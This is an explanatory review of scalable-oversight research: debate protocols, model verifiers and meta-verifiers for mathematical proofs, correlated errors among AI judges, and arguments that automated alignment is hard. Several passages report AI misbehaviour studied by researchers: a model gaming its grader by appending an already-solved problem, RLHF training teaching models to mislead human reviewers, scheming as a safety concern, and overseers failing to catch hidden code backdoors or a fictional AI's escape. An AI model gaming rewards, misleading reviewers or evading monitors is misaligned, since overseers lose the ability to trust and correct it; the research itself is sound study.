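Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a person check only what two models disagree about. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), each model answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

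In one example debate, two models, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather, because the debate follows a single line of argument and a model that abandons its line loses. If Alice cannot answer the point about the express service, Bob wins.

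A debate can take far fewer judgements than checking every part. Finding the best of 64 destinations by comparing them in pairs takes 63 comparisons, but the judge of a debate may need to make only one. The first model, Alice, has to open with the best destination, because otherwise the second model, Bob, would name a better one. This requires both models to know which destination is best and the judge to be able to compare the two they name.

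Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They model the human judge as an algorithm whose running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If a model can give the judge a proposed solution, the judge can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two models with unlimited computing power debate for a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can solve problems in PSPACE, which covers every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes.

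Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 50,847,535 primes below one billion, which is one too many. She must also give a count for each half of the range. At least one of those counts has to be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half, and so on. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

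The same halving would narrow the 40-step proof to one step in at most six rounds. Since all the steps are already on paper, Bob can name step 23 directly, which leaves the graduate one inference to judge instead of 41 questions. Irving and colleagues imagine this for a proof thousands of pages long, in which the critic has to say where the *first* mistake is and so can't move on to another target when an objection fails.

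Debate should also reduce false rejections. A graduate who judges each step correctly 99% of the time has a 33% chance of wrongly faulting at least one step of a sound 40-step proof. In a debate, Bob can challenge only one step, so the risk falls to 1% if the graduate's errors are random slips. If particular steps reliably mislead the graduate and Bob knows which ones, he will challenge one of those, and the risk returns to 33%. For the flawed proof, the graduate has a 99% chance of recognising the error in step 23 under either method, but in a debate Bob has to find it first.

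In the proposal's only experiment, which involved no people or language, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the one arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time.

### How little the judge has to read

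*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of bits a judge must read in a theoretical debate over a calculation made up of s simple logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the operation's result and two inputs, which take three more. For a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits, and doubling the number of operations adds only one.

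A bit is much less than a human judgement. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misapplies the rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would be anywhere near as efficient.

The result also assumes that Bob knows where the error is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when Bob has to search for it. In its example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. One-sixth is a quarter of two-thirds, so a paper picked at random from those Alice listed as supporting has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. Ten random picks would expose it about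 94% of the time.

If Alice instead said that 50 out of 99 papers supported the claim, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he can show this.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example because Bob's chance is 1 in 4. If every claim splits into further claims over d levels, Bob needs on the order of ρᵈ attempts. With three levels and 99 subclaims at each split, ρᵈ is 64, while the bottom of the tree has 970,299 claims. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Their guarantee holds for every individual question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an earlier protocol whose guarantee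 holds only on average.

The 40-step proof suits this protocol badly because one false step invalidates the whole proof. If Bob picks a step at random, he has a 1 in 40 chance of choosing step 23. He could also object that the argument is too sensitive, and might then win even if the proof were sound. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction on arguments that depend on fuzzy human judgements, since a long chain of such judgements deserves suspicion. But mathematics consists largely of long chains of reasoning, so the restriction would exclude many of the answers that are hardest to check.

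### Parts or critiques

Debate and recursive critique have a common starting point. Irving and colleagues observe that a claimed flaw in an answer may itself be flawed, and so on, and they present debate as the natural limit of this series. C¹ and C² are much like successive turns in a debate. But in Wen and colleagues' protocol there is more to read at each level, whereas debaters have to contest a specific point, and the dispute is supposed to narrow.

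| Method | What a person judges | Who has to find step 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every part | 41 small questions | Nobody, because someone checks every step |
| Formal proof | Whether the theorem says what is meant | The computer |
| Debate | The disputed step | The opposing model |
| C³ | The question, in light of two responses, two critiques and two C² judgements | An earlier critic, or the judge |

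Checking every part does not depend on anyone suspecting the right step, but somebody has to think of all the questions in advance. If the graduate's list left out the question about the last line, the proof would pass on its 40 correct steps. A critic or debater who reads the whole proof could notice a problem in the last line without being prompted. One way to combine the approaches is to have critics check the list of questions. *PaperBench* similarly proposes that models critique rubrics before graders use them.

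## The case for training machines to check critiques

Models can write criticisms much faster than people can read them, and many of the criticisms are wrong. When CriticGPT reported a bug that didn't exist, a person had to check the report to find the mistake. Proponents of meta-verification would train models to do most of this checking. People would supply the first labels and then review the cases the models could not settle.

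The simplest version uses existing models without further training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried this on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for high-school students. The model writes a proof, then lists the proof's faults in a bug report. In an optional step, it reviews each item and deletes any that aren't real faults. It then revises the proof and checks it again. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five out of five checks. With each of three leading models, the system solved five of the six problems.

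Requiring five passes reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections. If one check misses a particular flaw 40% of the time, five independent checks will all miss it about 1% of the time. But if one check passes a sound proof 90% of the time, all five will pass it only 59% of the time. Deleting false complaints helps because they cause those rejections. Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom missed critical errors but sometimes objected to steps that mathematicians would not consider gaps. They did not measure how often either happened.

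### Right scores for wrong reasons

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model to check critiques. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

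The verifier scores proofs on the same scale. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns this reward during training:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The reward does not depend on which faults the verifier reports. Experts would score the 40-step proof 0 because of the division in step 23. A verifier that gives a 0 earns the full reward whether it reports this division or an invented mistake in step 12.

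Verifiers often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 proofs that experts had analysed in detail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its reasons also had to agree with the experts' analysis, the figure fell to 55.1%. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points.

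To discourage invented faults, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. An analysis gets 0 if every fault it reports is false, and 0.5 if some are real and some are not. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is inaccurately worded or its score doesn't match the faults. The verifier's reward becomes:

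R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Since the formula multiplies the three terms, the verifier that invented a mistake in step 12 now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. A verifier that reports step 23 correctly but adds an invented mistake earns 0.5.

With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these quality grades, and the researchers had trained the verifier to earn high grades from it. Some of the increase may therefore mean only that the verifier learned what the meta-verifier accepts.

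Kong and colleagues ran a more independent test. They trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, then scored both only on how well their verdicts matched the experts'. Adding reasons raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 67.3% to 72.1% and barely changed the share of valid proofs accepted. The test had 94 proofs, so the gain was fewer than five proofs.

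DeepSeek's meta-verifier also checks for only one kind of mistake. Its instructions are to ignore anything positive in an analysis, and to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. This protects against false rejections but not false acceptances. While expert scores are available, R_score discourages false acceptances, because a verifier that gives the 40-step proof a 1 when the expert score is 0 earns 1 − |1 − 0| = 0. Without expert scores, the only protection against them is to check the proof many times.

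### Labelling proofs automatically

Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and assesses them. The accuracy of its assessment counts for 24% of its reward, so the model can get 0.24 for a wrong proof if it assesses the proof accurately, but nothing if it calls the proof perfect. As the model improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new labels for such proofs.

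At first, people supplied these labels with a model's help. The verifier wrote several analyses of each proof, and people reviewed the faults it reported. Reviewing reported faults is what the meta-verifier does, so Shao and colleagues automated the process:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes *m* separate assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
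3. The system finds the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least *k* of the analyses with that score are valid, the score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

The paper does not give values for *n*, *m* and *k*. Suppose the verifier writes eight analyses of the 40-step proof, and each has a 20% chance of finding the error in step 23. Suppose also that two valid analyses are enough to give the proof a 0, and that the meta-verifier never makes a mistake. About half the time, at least two analyses find the error and the proof correctly gets a 0. About a third of the time, only one does, and the proof goes to an expert or is discarded. About one time in six, none does, and the flawed proof gets a 1. With 32 analyses, the chance that all of them miss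 the error falls below 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but models often make the same ones.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human annotators entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no agreement rate. Experts graded the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results are good evidence that the training works for competition mathematics, but weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, since a model can improve even if a fair number of its training labels are wrong.

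It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from checking critiques and how much from checking repeatedly. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways for a model to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human labels or reference answers. The researchers trained a grader on each set of labels and tested the graders on solutions that human experts had marked. The scores below combine accuracy on correct and flawed solutions.

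| How the model produced the training labels | Grader's score |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| 16 checks, with a vote on the final verdict | 66.6 |
| The same vote, followed by a critique of the chosen check | 66.9 |
| 16 checks, with a vote on every step | 67.5 |

Adding a critique of the check gained only 0.3 points, while voting on every step gained 0.9. The step-by-step vote also agreed with the researchers' marks on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. But the critique came from the same model with a different prompt. A model trained on experts' grades of critiques might have gained more.

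### Sorting alleged errors

DeepSeek designed its loop to work without annotators. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) keep an expert as the final judge and try to reduce the number of bad solutions that reach the expert. Their system, OSVerify, was developed at Stanford University and uses one model to point out possible errors and another to check them.

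The proposer splits a solution into two consecutive parts and then splits each part again, producing up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole, two halves and four quarters. It checks each piece for errors with the full solution as context. It could therefore examine steps 21 to 30 of the proof closely and still detect, when it reaches step 31, that step 8 doesn't apply there.

The validator then classifies each proposed error as *not real*, *minor* or *substantial*. The division in step 23 is substantial and a misspelt name is minor. A proposed error is not real if an assumption made earlier in the proof rules it out. The validator votes 16 times on each error, and the solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. The system rejects solutions whose score reaches a threshold and passes the rest to an expert.

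Whether a flaw is minor or substantial depends on a standard that people have to write. For one set of research problems, Nie and colleagues accept expert-level proof sketches, so a missing lemma can be minor if it is clear how to prove it. Under their olympiad standard, the same omission could make the proof fail.

The approach assumes that checking a single proposed error is easier than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues tested this on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research-level mathematics problems. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors.

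This directly supports the idea behind recursive critique, but the two figures are not fully comparable. People labelled the whole solutions, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial. If the two models share misconceptions, 0.90 is too high. The figure also leaves out errors that the proposer never found.

A comparison of the complete systems avoids both problems, because it uses labels that people assigned or confirmed and counts errors that the proposer missed. The baseline has the model judge each whole solution 16 times and counts the votes. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

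| Set of solutions | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, from the undergraduate competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, recent competition-level problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions left for experts by 46%, or by 57% with a validator trained on labelled errors. On FirstProof-Eval, the baseline did no better with 64 votes than with 16. The researchers used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a situation where the problems are too hard for the verifier to solve reliably.

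They also chose the thresholds using the test solutions, which inflates the results of every method in the table. In a separate check, they set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting, with its threshold set the same way, rejected no solutions.

### How many reviews an expert has to do

Nie and colleagues also give a formula for the expert's workload. Let *p* be the share of candidate solutions that are valid. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions that the verifier rejects, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For every valid solution that survives, the expert has to review this many:

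reviews = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the valid solution itself. The fraction is the number of invalid solutions that get through for each valid one that does.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate solutions are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of those. On average, 47.5 of the 50 valid solutions reach the expert. If the verifier rejects 35.9% of the 950 invalid solutions, the other 609 also reach the expert, or 12.8 for each valid one. The expert does 13.8 reviews per valid solution kept. The formula simplifies to 1 + 20 × (1 − TNR) with these values of *p* and FNR.

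| Method | TNR on FirstProof-Eval | Reviews per valid solution kept |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0% | 20 |
| Voting on whole solutions | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The saving is large, but even the best method leaves the expert with more than seven bad solutions for each good one. The saving also depends on the assumption that 5% of solutions are valid, because a verifier saves the most work when good solutions are rare. In FirstProof-Eval, 35 of the 94 solutions are valid, and with that mix the expert needs only 2.1, 1.7 and 1.7 reviews per valid solution under the three methods. With so few valid solutions, the 5% limit on false rejections allows just one, so the test can't measure the false rejection rate precisely.

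The formula assumes that all reviews are equally long and that the expert always reaches the right verdict. Both assumptions are probably too generous, because the invalid solutions that survive are likely to be the most convincing.

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models on current research. It found mistakes, which experts confirmed, in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined, though the main conclusions held after corrections. In a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years, it caught a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had overlooked. These cases show that a machine can point experts to real errors they had missed, but not how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss, which determines whether the method saves time.

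### Testing a critique by repairing the fault

Another way to check a critique is to fix the alleged fault and see whether the complaint still holds. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2027) applies this idea to code reviews. If a reviewer complains that a function never checks for a missing value, adding the check should make the complaint invalid, while changing an unrelated function should make no difference. If the function already had the check, the complaint was false from the start. For the 40-step proof, the repair would be to handle x = 2 separately, and the unrelated change might be to reword step 4.

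CIVER's repair test depends on a model's judgement, not on running the program. A trained model scores how believable the complaint is for the original code, the repaired code and the code with an unrelated change. A second trained component then uses the differences between the scores to judge the complaint.

The method works well when the right repair is known. According to the paper's tables, when tested on pairs of defective and repaired programs, it scored the complaint higher for the defective version in 84% to 89% of cases, although the abstract gives 77%. The gain was small on ordinary review comments. The method's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the reviewing model alone, and false complaints fell from 2.14 to 1.65 per proposed code change. One likely reason for the small gain is that a false complaint has no correct repair to test.

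Song and colleagues also measured the harm from false complaints. A coding agent working on 121 software issues fixed 61% of them without any review. Accurate reviews raised this to 93%, while false ones lowered it to 53%. A bad critique can therefore be worse than none when a model acts on it without a person checking it.

For images, a fixed rule can replace the model that judges critiques. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to draw a box around the part of an image that doesn't match its description. The reward is the area shared by this box and the annotated box, divided by the total area they cover. On a test of visual verification, verifiers trained with this rule scored within 0.1 percentage points of verifiers trained with another model grading their written explanations. A persuasive but wrong explanation can't earn a reward under this rule,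 but someone has to annotate the faulty regions first. A proof verifier could similarly earn a reward for naming step 23, but a matching step number would not show that it had identified what was wrong there.

### Who checks the meta-verifier

The meta-verifier can also be wrong, so it seems to need a checker of its own. If every checker is another model, each one will need checking too, and the process will never end. A natural solution is to check the meta-verifier against human judgement. Experts graded both the proofs and the verifier's analyses for DeepSeekMath-V2, so the researchers could compare the meta-verifier with people directly instead of building another model to check it.

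People can also audit a sample of the system's later labels. If experts checked 300 randomly chosen labels and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the labels were wrong. This would take far less work than labelling everything. The sample has to include proofs that the system accepted, because checking only the faults the system reported would never reveal the ones it missed.

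The best figures for agreement with experts come from an easier task than checking critiques of new proofs. In Kong and colleagues' study, a meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but it was given the experts' analysis of each proof and had only to compare two analyses. With a new proof, a meta-verifier has no expert analysis to use and must work out whether a given step is wrong.

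Training also rewards models for exploiting whatever the human labels failed to cover. When Rahman and colleagues used a trained grader to reward a model for solving mathematics problems, the model learned to end its answers with an unrelated problem it had already solved. The grader marked that problem instead and gave perfect scores, while the model's accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by restricting the format of answers. They noticed the failure because the tests had answer keys, which would not exist for the problems that meta-verification is ultimately meant to handle.

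The human labels contain errors too. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, which mathematicians with PhD-level training had annotated, and found that 5 of the 42 solutions marked valid were invalid. One of them included the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. Two squares side by side under one wide rectangle are a counterexample, because the cut between the squares stops at the rectangle above. A meta-verifier trained on the original label would have learned to reject a correct critique of that solution.

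Human labels and audits can therefore keep a meta-verifier reliable on work that experts can judge, as long as both continue as the work changes. DeepSeek dropped human annotators in its last two rounds, when the proofs were presumably hardest to check. If no available expert could follow a proof, people could neither provide training labels nor audit the result, so the only evidence for trusting the meta-verifier would be its record on easier proofs.

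## The case that some judgements cannot be built from smaller ones

Critique, decomposition and meta-verification all replace a hard judgement with smaller ones, and depend on the small judgements adding up to a correct large one. Sceptics think they often won't. The most developed version of their argument comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Geoffrey Irving, one of the argument's four authors, also co-wrote the original debate proposal.

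*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into making AI safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. This is a very demanding annotation because it grades a model using a whole body of research. The paper argues that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

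### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument uses Leike's distinction between *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture, which people can do even though it is hard to specify what makes the picture show one. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence, until later experiments corrected them. An over-optimistic safety assessment is harder to correct, because developers might release a dangerous AI before anyone noticed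 the mistake.

The 40-step proof suits decomposition because it is crisp. If two checkers disagree about step 23, one can show the other that x may equal 2. Few parts of a safety assessment can be settled this way. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the next AI, and experts may disagree about this one part as much as they do about the whole assessment. It can be split again into questions about how similar the two models and the two situations are, but these are questions of the same kind.

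Jacob Pfau, another of the four, argues in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that fuzzy judgements are also hard to isolate. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of them, including what to plot and which patterns to mention. Reviewers can't send the fuzzy parts to an expert if those parts are spread throughout the work.

### Errors that survive human approval

Bowkis and colleagues also expect the remaining errors to be concentrated in places reviewers do not check, because training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

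Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time, and that training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. Reviewers find 50 errors in the first round, and training leaves 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones. They find 9 in the second round and only 4 or 5 in the third. By then, the number of errors found has fallen by 91%, but the number present has fallen by only 59%, to 41, almost all of them subtle.

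Training may also produce new errors of the kind reviewers miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares models trained on an imperfect human-approval reward with models trained on a reward for being correct. Training for approval led people to accept many more wrong answers. Training for correctness did this much less, but raised approval only slightly or even lowered it. On question-answering tasks, the explanations from the model trained for correctness were generally unconvincing, and people often marked themselves unsure.

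Some mistakes may escape notice because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They acknowledge that people can still catch many errors in current models' work fairly easily. Their claim that errors will become harder to find is largely a prediction about harder tasks, though the 2024 experiment supports it.

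### Combining forty verdicts

They concede that decomposition is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but consider how far this holds an open question. Even where it holds, splitting a judgement can make the final verdict worse, because small errors accumulate.

Suppose a checker passes each sound step of a proof with probability 0.98. If the mistakes are independent, a flawless 40-step proof passes with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If the same checker passes 70% of sound proofs when reading them whole, they would reject more sound proofs by checking step by step, even though each step is much easier to judge. To match 70%, the checker would have to pass at least 99.1% of sound steps.

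One remedy is to have three people check every step and go with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them wrongly reject a sound step with this probability:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The flawless proof then passes about 95% of the time. But if all three checkers make mistakes on the same steps, the second and third add nothing and the figure falls back to 45%. The same problem affects recursive critique when a critic has to choose between two wrong answers that share a mistake.

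### Ten studies with one assumption

A proof has a clear rule for combining the verdicts on its steps, because every step must hold. In a safety assessment, each part gives a probability, and the right way to combine the probabilities depends on how the parts are related. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

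They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the odds of "safe" against "unsafe" start even, and each paper favours "safe" by two to one. If the papers are independent, the odds multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of "unsafe". Now suppose there is a fixed 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers say nothing either way:

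P(unsafe) = 0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 5%

The risk is about 50 times higher, although each paper may be a fair account of its own evidence. Adding more papers based on the same theory cannot bring the risk below 5%.

This calculation leaves out the evidence that ten favourable results out of ten provide about the theory itself. Suppose that when the theory is true, each paper favours "safe" with probability 2/3 if the AI is safe and 1/3 if it is not. If a false theory would make every paper favour "safe" regardless, the perfect record is evidence that the theory is false, and the chance of "unsafe" rises to 46%. If a false theory would make the results random, the same record suggests that the theory is true, and the chance of "unsafe" is 0.7%. The assessor therefore needs to know how the theory would fail as well as how likely it is to fail.

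A critique could help with part of this, because "all ten papers assume the same theory" is a short claim that a person can confirm. Deciding how much to discount the papers is much harder, and the question doesn't come up when each paper is reviewed on its own. Some connections are also harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and that the dependence can change suddenly when a new model gains an ability that many papers had ruled out.

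### How often models make the same mistakes

If models do most of the checking, the value of an extra checker depends on how often different models fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this that corrects for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

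They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers as 71% correct and a larger Llama model's as 67%, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

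*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

Later work expresses these overlaps as a number of independent votes. If a panel has *k* judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

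independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The panel is worth one vote per judge when ρ is 0 and only one vote in total when ρ is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) covers models that bet on the answers to questions.

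| Panel | Correlation of errors | Independent votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| Five small models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Ten copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* |

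In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on about 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

If the three checkers of the 40-step proof had errors as correlated as those of the three strong models in the table, the flawless proof would pass about 63% of the time. That is closer to the 45% for a single checker than to the 95% for three independent ones. The estimate assumes that all three checkers make each shared mistake, and that a correlation measured on one task holds on another.

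A panel can be accurate even when it is equivalent to only a few independent votes. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the majority vote of three strong models was right 93% of the time on one test, while that of five small models, equivalent to 2.8 independent votes, was right only 71% of the time. Some overlap in errors is also unavoidable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but an event that surprises everyone would give even excellent forecasters similar errors.

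Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Unrelated models will tend to fail on the same questions if some questions are harder than others. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, the correlations in the data Kim and colleagues used shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that falls in a blind spot shared by all the models would look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to disappear, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They conclude that one dataset shows some real similarity between models and that the other is inconclusive.

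Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of that gap.

If three checkers all miss the error in step 23, their vote on the proof is equally unhelpful whether they missed it because it is subtle or because they had similar training. The cause matters more for finding a remedy, since a different kind of checker may not share a blind spot that came from training but may still miss a subtle error.

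### When the checker is weaker than the model

Varied checkers may still fail if all of them are much less capable than the model they check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model tries to get past an overseer:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters.
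- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a deliberately hidden flaw in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. They then estimated how skill in each role rises with a model's general rating on a public chatbot leaderboard. The overseer's estimated chance of success against an opponent with a general rating 400 points higher was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The chance of success generally fell further as the gap grew.

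These estimates assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. All the steps have to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply, as in the proof. Extra steps helped most in games where overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code the opponents gained more, and once the gap was large enough, a single step was best.

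The exact percentages deserve little weight because they extrapolate from older models playing roles, and a wargame is very different from annotation. The overseen models were also trying to win, whereas Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns unintended errors. The result for Debate is partly encouraging, because on one set of questions stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a method tested with a small capability gap will work with a large one.

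In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is more hopeful that the gaps will stay small. He expects AI systems to take over alignment research through many incremental improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards along the way. But he grants that fuzzy tasks, such as applying research taste, may be the bottleneck.

### More checkers or different ones

Adding checkers, the simplest reply to the sceptics, soon stops helping when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.39, no panel can be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's study, five judges provided 90% as many effective independent votes as nine. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

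Varied checkers are more promising. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong models and those of small ones. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. On the test where strong models were far more accurate, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models from different companies (93.3%). On a safety test where the strong models had little advantage, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. People may add even more variety. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models, but has not tested panels that combine people and models.

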